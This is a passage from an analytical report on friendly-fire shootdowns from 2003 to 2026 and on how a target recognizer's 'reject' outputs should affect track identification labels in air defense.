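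The software based this classification on several criteria, including the target's flight path and the lack of an IFF reply. Its designers had set a broad range of flight paths to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. An aircraft descending to land near a radar can fit such a range. The British board thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have, and Flight International (2004) quotes the British finding that they "should have been much tauter".

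The Tornado's crew had no reason to think they looked like a missile. They flew the approach at the approved speed and height. Their encrypted IFF had passed a ground check, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the board found no evidence that the equipment answered any query during the mission. It suspected a power failure, and later found that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew had procedures for flying without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed.

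The battery's query equipment worked in the encrypted mode but had no codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. An aircraft whose encrypted IFF failed therefore had no second way of identifying itself to the crew. Loading the codes was harder because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, and could not see the wider air picture.

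A rough calculation shows how the two weaknesses combined. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the campaign. Suppose one flight in 500 had an undetected IFF failure and one descent in 50 fitted the missile criteria. If every aircraft had descended past a Patriot battery and the two problems were independent, between one and two flights would have had both. Making the criteria ten times tighter or IFF failures ten times rarer would have cut that figure tenfold, so commanders could have made the accident much less likely without perfecting either one.

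With tighter criteria, a battery might not classify an unusual missile until too late. This risk depends on which missiles the enemy has. Criteria broad enough for every country's missiles make sense for a battery that might face any of them, but less sense when commanders know whom they are fighting.

### "Perceived self-defense"

American investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. They found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found no fault with the soldiers, but it considered the rules too weak to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as a missile.

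These conclusions are compatible. The self-defense rule was meant for a crew facing an attack, but here the main evidence of an attack was the software's label, so the permission to fire was only as reliable as that label. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not covered false alarms or the particular threats in Iraq.

The British board thought that the system might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. In terms of the earlier calculation of when to wait, another look had a good chance of correcting the error. But the false label led the crew to believe that a missile was diving at their radar, so they thought waiting would probably get them killed.

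### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, from a summary that US Central Command released:

1. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and told its command center.
2. The command center designated the jet's path as a missile track.
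3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected the jet and decided that it was a missile, aimed at the battery and the unit it was protecting.
4. The command center ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The Defense Science Board adds that one of the two aircraft lost was classified as a ballistic missile. The other was the Tornado, so this must have been the F/A-18. Patriot was there to shoot down ballistic missiles, so this label too made the aircraft a permitted target, although people at the command center still had to give the order to fire.

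The operators who attacked the Tornado were almost cut off from other units, but those who attacked the F/A-18 were in contact with one another. Their matching reports reinforced their error, leaving them, according to Central Command, "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The matching reports justified that confidence only if their errors were independent. Suppose there is one enemy missile for every 4,000 friendly flights, and a battery is 1,000 times as likely to report "missile" for a real missile as for a friendly aircraft. After one report, the probability of a missile is only 20 percent. A second, independent report would raise it to 99.6 percent. But if both batteries use the same radar and software and always make the same errors, the probability stays at 20 percent after the second report. The command center's designation also adds no evidence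 if it repeats the first battery's report.

The public summary does not explain why the batteries mistook a jet for a much faster missile. The cause could have been the software, the radar data, the operators or some combination. There is therefore good evidence that broad criteria caused the misidentification of the Tornado, but no such evidence for the F/A-18.

### The F-16

In the third incident, SpaceNews reports, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days after the loss of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board describes an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery that the aircraft's crew mistook for an enemy missile system. It lists no deaths.

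A pilot whose equipment warns of a missile radar may have only seconds to judge whose radar it is. This friendly radar locked on by mistake, and the pilot may have taken the lock-on as proof that it was hostile, since locking on to an aircraft is often the last step before firing. The public accounts do not give the label on the pilot's display or the rule the pilot relied on.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

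The board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. The first was the encrypted IFF mode, which "performed very poorly". Exercises had already exposed the problem many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

It pointed out that, with 41,000 flights and about 60 fire units, Patriot batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare failure could then cause an accident. For example, a rate of one fatal error per million observations would be enough to produce two shootdowns in two million observations. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million independent trials without an error to rule out a rate that high, far more than any test program is likely to run.

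The second shortfall was poor sharing of information. In the board's view, the links and software for routinely exchanging and matching tracks among Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these exchanges took place. The board said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

The third was the way crews operated Patriot. The system was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people may react too slowly. But the campaign had 41,000 friendly flights and nine ballistic missile engagements, a ratio the board gives as 4,000 to 1.

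When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even a good classifier can be wrong most of the times it reports a missile. If it caught all nine missiles but also mislabeled one in 1,000 of the roughly 41,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would report 41 false missiles, and only 18 percent of its missile labels would be right. If it mislabeled one in 10,000, 69 percent would be right. According to the board's summary, Patriot units engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft.

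The board recommended repairing the IFF system, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the shared air picture, and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. The Tornado case suggests that safe corridors need careful planning. The aircraft was already following an approved approach, but the planners had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

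More operator control is the least certain of these remedies. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without adding much delay. But people were already involved in both shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and almost no information beyond what the software gave them, and a command center reviewed the F/A-18 track and ordered the launch. More authority would have helped them only if they also had evidence that could contradict the software, such as the flight plans or a track from a radar plane. Better data links would supply that evidence, provided they carried independent data and didn't just repeat the same error.

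### Were the aircraft shot as unknowns?

The evidence suggests that Patriot crews shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 because each aircraft was wrongly classified as a missile, not because it was labeled "unknown". The missile classification permitted crews to fire, whereas "unknown" did not.

Patriot's limited role is the strongest support for this reading. Its crews were not assigned general air defense, so their mission gave them no reason to engage an aircraft merely because it was unidentified. The board states that the two aircraft were classified as missiles, and both American and British investigators describe the Tornado engagement as self-defense. If the software had rejected the Tornado as a poor match for any missile Iraq was likely to use, the battery would probably have had no grounds to fire.

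The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile, so the missing reply contributed directly to the Tornado's misclassification. Being unidentified did not by itself make the aircraft a target, but the British board concluded that a valid encrypted reply would have prevented the classification.

The region of data that Patriot's software counted as an anti-radiation missile extended well beyond the missiles anyone expected to meet. This problem was close to what Scheirer and colleagues call open space risk. The software did not make a forced choice between missile classes, since thousands of friendly flights passed without a battery shooting at them as missiles. The remedy is a tighter boundary around the class, not just an extra "unknown" button for the operator.

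McCarthy points out that such an accident did not require misclassification, because a missile system could fail to classify a target at all and still allow an engagement, which would be the danger under weapons free. This danger may become more relevant to Patriot, because the Defense Science Board expected future wars to require defense against aircraft and missiles at the same time. Crews would then have permission to engage some aircraft, so they could still engage a track as an unknown aircraft even if the software did not classify it as a missile.

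The Vincennes fits this reading less well. Its crew also misidentified the target's type, but if Crowe was right, the label "unidentified assumed hostile" alone would have led to the same result.

### Unknown tracks that ended safely

All these investigations began because something had gone wrong. Crews handle many other unidentified aircraft without an accident, and those cases rarely leave a public record, so the investigations can't be used to calculate how dangerous an unknown label is. Investigators could write the same 10 reports on aircraft shot down in error whether crews had labeled 100 aircraft unknown or a million, but the label would be far more dangerous in the first case.

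The Fogarty report contains rare information about challenges that did not end in a shootdown. The 150 radio challenges in the month before the shootdown included one to a British Airways flight that was landing in Dubai on 8 June. The pilot acknowledged the warship's challenge and turned as instructed, which led to a near miss with another civilian aircraft. No one fired, so the encounter would count as a success if only shootdowns were counted as failures. It entered the record because air traffic controllers formally protested.

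Even with good records, investigators can't be sure what a crew would have done if a track had been labeled differently. On the Vincennes, several people remembered the airliner descending, although the tapes showed it climbing. The tapes also don't show what Rogers had called up on the console, because that part of the system kept no data that analysts could extract. Crowe's opinion was that the captain would have fired on an unidentified track, but the records can't confirm it.

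For Patriot, the most useful missing figure is how often the software classified a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire. If the software made this error 20 times in the campaign, the operators caught 18 of the errors, and giving them more time and control might let them catch most of the rest. If it made the error only twice, they caught neither, and the case for relying on them is much weaker. The board's public summary gives the number of flights, missiles and fire units, but not the number of false missile labels.

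## Mistaken engagements from 2020 to 2026

Operators can catch a false label only if they have evidence that contradicts it. In two shootdowns since 2020, other people on the same side had that evidence. Iranian military controllers had cleared the airliner that an Iranian missile crew then shot down, and staff on an American carrier could see that a cruiser was firing at the carrier's own jets. Much less is known about the other cases, and the official accounts of the two 2026 cases are only a few sentences long.

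### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On the morning of 8 January 2020, a missile crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defenses were on alert for retaliation, but the civilian airport had stayed open.

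Iran's civil aviation investigators published their final report in March 2021. In their account, the crew of a mobile Tor missile launcher moved it during the night and failed to realign it with north, so every direction on its display was wrong by a little over 100 degrees. An airliner heading northwest, at about 310 degrees, would have appeared to be heading northeast, at about 55. The operator saw what looked like a target approaching Tehran from the southwest and tried to report it to the coordination center, but the message never got through. The rules did not allow the operator to fire without an order from the center, but the operator fired without one and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

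The alignment error only partly explains the misidentification, because rotating the display changes a target's bearing and heading but not its distance, height or speed, or whether it is approaching the launcher. The head of the Guards' aerospace force said three days later that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile. But flight 752 was climbing through about 8,000 feet at about 275 knots, and most cruise missiles fly much faster and stay low.

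The error kept the operator from seeing that the aircraft was coming from the airport's runway and following a normal departure route. With a correctly aligned display, procedural identification would probably have been enough.

Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, had its own forensic team review the evidence. In June 2021 the team concluded that the operator had probably acted alone and misidentified the aircraft, and it found no sign that anyone had planned the shootdown. It also complained that Iran had offered little evidence for its explanation, so the account of a misaligned launcher depends mainly on statements by the Iranian government, whose forces shot down the aircraft.

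If this account is right, the operator at the launcher mislabeled a track that was correctly identified elsewhere. Civil controllers had obtained military clearance for the flight before it left, and its transponder was broadcasting its identity to anyone with a cheap receiver. Even a working radio might not have corrected the error at once, because the operator would have reported a target where there was none. An officer at the coordination center might have realized that the launcher was misaligned, or might have decided that every other radar had missed a missile.

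A recognizer would have had an advantage over the operator because an error in the display's north alignment doesn't change the echo from a 737's engines. Even an ambiguity reject between two kinds of airliner would have been strong evidence against a cruise missile. A poor-input reject would have left the track unknown, which would have been safer than the operator's guess. But the operator fired without the required permission, so a reject on the screen might not have prevented the launch unless the launcher's software also blocked it.

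### Tower 22

Early on 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, an American outpost in northeastern Jordan. It killed three soldiers and injured dozens. The United States blamed an Iran-backed militia. If the defenders made an error, it was letting an attacker through rather than engaging the wrong aircraft.

The next day, American officials told the Associated Press that the attacking drone had flown in low while an American drone was returning to the outpost. They suggested that the defenders had confused the two and so had not tried to shoot down the attacking drone. This explanation is plausible because most small drones carry no IFF transponder, which leaves a crew expecting a friendly drone with few ways to confirm that the one approaching is theirs.

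The Washington Post later reported a different early assessment, according to which the defenders may never have detected the drone, perhaps because it flew too low. The outpost also had no weapons that could shoot down a drone and relied on electronic equipment to jam or divert them.

Both versions come from unnamed officials describing first impressions, so neither can stand in for the findings of the Army's formal investigation. The difference matters a great deal for what a recognizer could have done:

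| What the defenders may have done | Track category | What a reject could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Never detected the drone | No track | Nothing, because the recognizer would have had no data |
| Detected it and took it for the returning drone | Friend or assumed friend | It might have prompted a second look |
| Detected it and could not tell what it was | Unknown | Very little, because they already knew they were unsure |

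The incident in the second row is the only one where a reject would have had much chance of helping, and even there the crew had good reason to expect a friendly drone. If the recognizer sometimes rejected friendly drones too, the crew could easily have attributed the reject to a bad viewing angle.

The simpler check of comparing the number of drones on radar with the number scheduled to return might have worked better. If the schedule listed one and the radar showed two, at least one was something else, however a recognizer labeled them. This check requires an up-to-date schedule and a radar that can detect both drones and separate them. Even a correct label would have helped little if the outpost's only defense was jamming, although a warning could have sent people to shelter.

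### USS Gettysburg

The best-documented case occurred in the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024 local time (21 December GMT). The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F fighters returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. The two crew members in the leading jet ejected before the first missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

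The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes much of it, and Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, drew up a chronology from it. Their accounts combine as follows:

| Greenwich time | Event | What the Gettysburg's crew believed | What others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16, which stays down until just after 21:00 | | |
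| Later that evening | The strike aircraft land, but some fighters and tankers stay up | All friendly aircraft are back on the carrier | More jets are still due to land |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks | They are "unknown", then anti-ship cruise missiles | |
| 23:25 | The ship announces that it is engaging and fires at the leading jet | It is a cruise missile | The jet has checked in to land; a lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly symbols on the supposed missile |
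| 23:26 | The ship fires at the second jet | It is another cruise missile | Someone has called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit |
| Until about 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire | | Word spreads that the targets may be friendly |

Shukla puts the first launch a minute earlier, at 23:24. Either way, the crew had at most two or three minutes between detecting the jets and firing at the first one. According to Marine Corps Times, the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

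The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes the jets as "unknown" contacts on the ship's screens that the crew then mistook for missiles. In 2003, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile. On the Gettysburg, the equipment failed to identify the jets as friendly, and the crew seem to have classified them as missiles themselves, although the published accounts don't rule out some prompting from the software.

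It is less clear which rule the crew was applying. Shukla describes the decision as self-defense, which would require the crew to believe that the ship or its neighbors were under attack. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which the retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer wrote before the investigation was finished, describes something closer to weapons free. Eyer writes that the strike group was under an air raid warning and its ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". If so, the crew was permitted to fire on the jets simply because they were "unknown", and the mistaken belief that they were missiles only made the decision easier.

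### Silence from a broken system

The jets carried encrypted IFF, but the ship's equipment for reading the replies was unreliable. Shukla reports that the encrypted mode failed an average of eleven times a day during the week before the shootdown. It failed five more times in the last five hours, each followed by a reset, and nobody reported these failures up the chain of command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several kinds of fault, including stale replies, encrypted replies that did not appear on the display, and replies that the system failed to match with shared radar tracks. The watch had changed while the last jets were returning, and the people on watch when the ship fired did not know that IFF was down.

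Suppose that a contact closing on the ship is as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that one friendly jet in 100 fails to answer a working IFF system. If the contact doesn't answer, the probability that it is friendly drops from 50 percent to about 1 percent. But if the ship's own equipment cannot display replies, neither jets nor missiles will appear to answer, and the probability stays at 50 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat the lack of a reply as near proof that the contact is a missile.

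The crew's other false belief, that most friendly aircraft had already landed, was as damaging. If it led them to think that only 1 contact in 50 could be friendly, they would still have put the chance at 1 in 50 after learning about the IFF fault. With both false beliefs, they would have put it at about 1 in 5,000. Correcting either error alone might not have stopped the launch.

The belief that everyone had landed came partly from poor planning. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to air defense. The Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this was a surprise. According to Shukla, the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, which did not cover the plan for the defending fighters. The ship was in charge of air and missile defense for the group, but The Aviationist notes that it had operated with the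 group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A ten-day joint exercise before the deployment had been cut to two days because there was no refueling ship.

The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage to recover a helicopter, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. A jet that the crew had identified before the gap in coverage could therefore reappear as a new, unlabeled contact. Eyer believes this happened. In his account, at least one operator had received a valid encrypted reply from the jet before the ship reduced its coverage, and somebody took the jet for a missile when it reappeared.

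The crew had barely put the two tracks through identification, because the ship's main test was not working and other evidence had little time to arrive. "Pending" would have been more accurate than "unknown". An IFF system that could report "query failed" instead of showing no reply would have given the crew the equivalent of a poor-input reject, and a reason to ask the carrier's crew what they knew.

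The jet's motion should also have raised doubts. Shukla puts the leading jet at 300 knots and descending through 2,000 feet at the first launch. Like flight 752, it was slow for a cruise missile. It was also high for a missile attacking a ship and far too fast for a typical propeller-driven attack drone. A recognizer that used speed and height might reasonably have rejected both missile and drone as labels.

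### Correct answers that did not arrive

In Eyer's account, the ship did have a correct identification from something close to a recognizer, an operator who monitored radar signals and identified the jet by its emissions. The operator apparently sent the report by pressing a button instead of calling it out, and the report got stuck in the ship's computer system. Eyer attributes this to faults that sometimes held up electronic warfare reports, encrypted IFF replies, and the positions that friendly aircraft broadcast over Link 16.

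Eyer relied on people who knew parts of the story. Shukla said both jets had switched off their electronic warfare equipment for landing, but that doesn't establish whether their radars were transmitting. The official findings do support Eyer's general account, as investigators confirmed problems with IFF, Link 16 position reports and the network that merges radar data from several ships. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue", and that engineers had found it across the fleet. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

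U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) leaves this out. Its summary attributes the error to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, a few paragraphs before it reports that the IFF system malfunctioned. Perhaps the Navy does not count software faults as mechanical, but someone who read only the summary would think the equipment had worked.

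Eyer writes that the ship's missile system sends an encrypted query before every shot and will not fire at a target that gives a valid answer. If he is right, this safeguard is a good way to catch an operator's mistake when IFF is working, but it had the same fault as the query that should have produced a "friend" label, because both fail when replies are lost.

The remaining safeguard was that other people could intervene. The strike group used "command by negation", under which a ship can act on its own judgment unless a superior objects. A superior's silence therefore counts as approval, and the battle watch captain said nothing for almost five minutes. Eyer adds that someone on the carrier announced over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to get through. The correct identification was available in the network before the second launch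 and probably before the first.

The investigators still held the captain responsible. They called the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", according to TWZ. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes their finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". These judgments seem fair if they refer to what the captain could have found out by asking, but harsher if they refer to what was on the display.

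How much a recognizer could have helped depends on its output. Any American recognizer should have the F/A-18 in its library, so with a good radar view it might have named the aircraft correctly. A bare reject would have given the crew a second "unknown" for a track that was already unknown, and a crew expecting missiles might have ignored it. A novelty reject from a recognizer whose library contained only missiles would have been more useful, because it would have indicated that the track did not look like any known missile. Any of these outputs would have had to reach the captain within about two minutes, through computers that were already losing messages.

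### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, three days into the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. The official American account is a short statement US Central Command published the same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It attributes the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming the weapon, and says that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that the cause is under investigation.

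In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service figures list all three jets as losses to friendly fire. The figures establish how the government counts the losses but don't explain why they happened.

The other details come from press reports. At first, many people assumed a Patriot battery was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still described this as the general consensus on 5 March. By then, TWZ had relayed a Wall Street Journal report, citing three unnamed people, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported the same, citing the magazine's own sources. Central Command declined to comment.

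The physical evidence favors the fighter as the cause. Video appears to show one F-15E falling with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the safe ejections suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. The official statement is compatible with this account because "air defenses" can include fighters. The account is still a reconstruction based on a video, unnamed sources and the opinion of a pilot who did not witness the incident.

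The likely error depends on which weapon was used. If a Patriot battery fired, its software or crew may have classified the jets as missiles, as happened in 2003. If a fighter fired, the pilot or a ground controller probably misjudged whose jets they were. The shootdown happened in daylight, at about 7 a.m., and a pilot close enough to use a heat-seeking missile might have been close enough to identify the jets by sight.

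Nobody has said publicly whether the three F-15Es had their IFF switched on. If each transponder fails on one flight in 100, and the failures are independent, all three would fail together on only one flight in a million. A shared cause is much more plausible than three separate failures. The American jets might all have had the wrong codes, or the Kuwaiti equipment might have failed to read their replies. Or perhaps nobody sent a query, or the shooter misidentified one jet and applied the same label to the other two because they were flying together.

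The former pilot said that even silence would be "not a basis to engage" without some sign of hostile intent. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. But neither the label on the tracks nor the Kuwaiti rules of engagement are in the public record, so it is unclear whether Kuwaiti forces attacked the jets as unknowns or mistook them for Iranian aircraft.

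If a recognizer had identified the jets as F-15s, that would have been almost conclusive evidence that they were not Iranian, because Iran does not fly the F-15. A reject could have helped only if the rules protected unknown aircraft. If the shooter was a fighter pilot, the most valuable reject might have been the pilot's own judgment that the jets were unknown, since an unsure pilot could have kept following them for another minute.

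### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (2026), Pentagon officials at first suspected an Iranian surface-to-air missile.

Two days after the loss, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this as the military's first public explanation. The command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches toward commercial ships and American forces, and that a full investigation was under way.

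The statement does not identify the other aircraft. The New Voice of Ukraine calls it a fighter, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes broader wording from Central Command. Slayton also notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the F-16.

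Abraham reports that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term is even less informative about identification, because it could cover at least three errors. The crew of the other aircraft might have labeled the F-16 as a drone or missile. They might have labeled it correctly and then selected the wrong track. Or they might have fired at a real drone with a missile that then homed in on the F-16.

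A recognizer's reject output could have helped mainly in the first case, by making the crew doubt that the target was a drone. In the second, a recognizer might have helped by rechecking the selected track just before launch. In the third, the track on the crew's display could have been labeled correctly throughout, and only a recognizer in the missile could have detected the switch. Central Command has not said which of these happened, or whether the F-16 was answering IFF queries at the time.

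## Which track category each kind of reject should produce

In most of these incidents, a reject could have helped only by changing what the crew or their software did next. Designers and commanders therefore have to decide beforehand what should happen to a track's category when the recognizer returns a reject instead of a type.

### Four possible rules

Four simple rules illustrate the main options:

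- The unknown rule: every reject makes the track "unknown".
- The no-change rule: a reject leaves the category as it was, and the software records "no type evidence".
- The suspect rule: a novelty reject makes the track "suspect", because friendly types should be in the library.
- The operator rule: a reject blocks automatic engagement and calls an operator.

Engineers could adopt the unknown rule almost by accident, because their research also uses the word "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* defines its task as putting every signal from a drone type absent from the training data into an extra class with that name. The paper is about drone types, but an engineer who connected its output directly to a crew's display would be applying the unknown rule to track categories.

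The risk is greater when one system determines both type and allegiance. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Matrix Research to use artificial intelligence (AI) for combat identification*, the US Air Force's CATCH program aims to determine automatically what an object is, whether it is friendly, enemy, neutral or unknown, and whether it is a threat. CATCH's designers will have to make sure that a failure to recognize an object's type doesn't automatically set its allegiance to "unknown".

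The no-change rule and the suspect rule are hypothetical, though each has a precedent. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a poor-input reject leaves the other evidence unchanged, much as it would under the no-change rule. The suspect rule resembles how sailors defend an aircraft carrier. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), they assume that an unidentified aircraft is hostile, and a returning pilot has to convince them otherwise. But they assume this because the ship is valuable, and would do so even if no recognizer had examined the aircraft.

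### A warning on a submarine

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an example of the operator rule on an imaginary submarine patrol. Software examines the view from the submarine's mast and labels two vessels civilian, but can't determine whether a third is civilian or military. A warning appears with the confidence for each label and the harm that a wrong choice could do.

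The officer has to click a button to continue, and the software logs the click. The software then highlights the parts of the image that favored each label and shows what each label would imply, either a fishing boat on a collision course or an attacker. The officer zooms in, sees that the "military" feature is a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive out of the way.

To show that this is realistic, the white paper gives a classifier's output for a photograph of a boat with a harpoon. The classifier, which had 20 ship classes, gave 28 percent to "training ship", which counted as roughly civilian, and 20 percent to the military class "patrol boat". The other 18 classes shared the remaining 52 percent. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suggest that the training data contained no whaling boats.

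If so, this was a case of novelty, and the warning presented it as a choice between two labels. The officer could resolve it by looking at the boat, but a radar crew often can't see the aircraft. If their display shows "F-14 or airliner" for an object that is neither, they may waste time deciding between two wrong answers. The design also relies on low confidence to reveal unfamiliar objects, so the cruise missile that got a 99 percent share for "F-14" would not have triggered a warning.

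The officer could also dive, which was safe whether the vessel was civilian or military. An air defense crew may have no action that is safe in both cases. The patrol is a scenario, so it provides no evidence about how real officers would respond to the warning.

### Labels that a reject should not erase

Suppose an aircraft gives a valid encrypted IFF reply and the crew labels it a friend. It then turns across the radar's line of sight, and the recognizer issues a poor-input reject. Under the unknown rule, the software changes the label to "unknown". If weapons free is in effect, the aircraft then loses its protection because of a bad viewing angle.

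The same rule can protect an attacker. If the crew has labeled a track hostile because the radar followed it from an enemy airfield, a poor-input reject would change the label to unknown. Under weapons tight, the crew could then fire at it only in self-defense or on a specific order. A reject could also change a pending track to unknown before anyone had checked its flight plan, and other units might think the check had been done.

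The no-change rule avoids all of these errors. Farrell criticizes leaving identifications unchanged after two tracks cross, but in that case the earlier evidence may belong to the wrong aircraft. A reject gives no reason to think the earlier evidence belongs to a different aircraft, so the crew should keep using it.

The weakness of the no-change rule is that its note, "no type evidence", is accurate only for poor input. A report of "757 or C-17" is evidence about type, and so is a clear signal that matches nothing in the library.

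Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) preserve more of this information in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*. Their software uses several classifiers to estimate an aircraft's type from its motion and radar reflection. If the classifiers disagree, it moves the conflicting belief to a group of types that have similar features. An older method, Yager's rule, moves the conflicting belief to the whole list of types, which Bhutia et al. consider too vague for a pilot to act on.

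The software then classifies the aircraft's intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, using rules about the aircraft's type and its movement relative to the pilot's own aircraft. So "suspicious" is based on what the target is and does, as "suspect" is in NATO's definition. In a test with eight types, the software classified type correctly 88 percent of the time and intent 93 percent. Bhutia and colleagues generated the test data themselves, so these figures may not hold for real aircraft.

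### Is an unfamiliar aircraft suspect?

There is a reasonable argument for the suspect rule. An air force can record its own aircraft from every angle, and airliners are easy to observe. The enemy's newest aircraft are the hardest to record, so a clear signal that matches nothing might well come from one of them. An unfamiliar signal could also count as a "characteristic" of the aircraft, which is one of the permitted grounds for the suspect label.

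How strong this evidence is depends on how often the recognizer rejects hostile tracks compared with all others:

odds of hostility after a reject = odds before × (share of hostile tracks rejected / share of other tracks rejected)

Suppose the recognizer issues novelty rejects for 40 percent of hostile tracks and 5 percent of others. A reject then multiplies the odds of hostility by 8, which raises a 2 percent chance of hostility to 14 percent and a 50 percent chance to 89 percent. In Ralston's cost-based example, the label "unknown-assume enemy" became the best choice when the chance of hostility reached 41 percent. A reject from this recognizer would take a track to that point only if the track was already at least 8 percent likely to be hostile.

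The picture changes if friendly forces bring new equipment. Suppose an ally arrives with drones that are missing from the library, and the recognizer rejects 40 percent of those too:

| Share of non-hostile tracks that are new allied drones | A reject multiplies the odds by | From 2% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 14% | 89% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 9% | 82% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 6% | 77% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 4% | 64% |
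| All | 1 | 2% | 50% |

In the last row, a novelty reject is no evidence of hostility. The same is true in any area where the crew only has to distinguish hostile drones from the new allied ones.

The factor of 8 also depends on the enemy using types missing from the recognizer's library. A recognizer that rejects 5 percent of familiar targets and 40 percent of unfamiliar ones, roughly the rates Li and colleagues measured, would reject 40 percent of hostile tracks only if every hostile type were missing. If one hostile track in ten were of a missing type, it would reject 8.5 percent of all hostile tracks, and the factor would be only 1.7. The suspect rule therefore works best against an enemy whose equipment is mostly missing from the library.

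In practice, recognizers often lack data on friendly aircraft types. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that improvised alliances make it harder to share identification technology, which would probably include recordings of each ally's aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe many friendly small drones as "similar or identical" to threatening ones. If both sides fly the same model, the recognizer should reject each side's drones about equally often.

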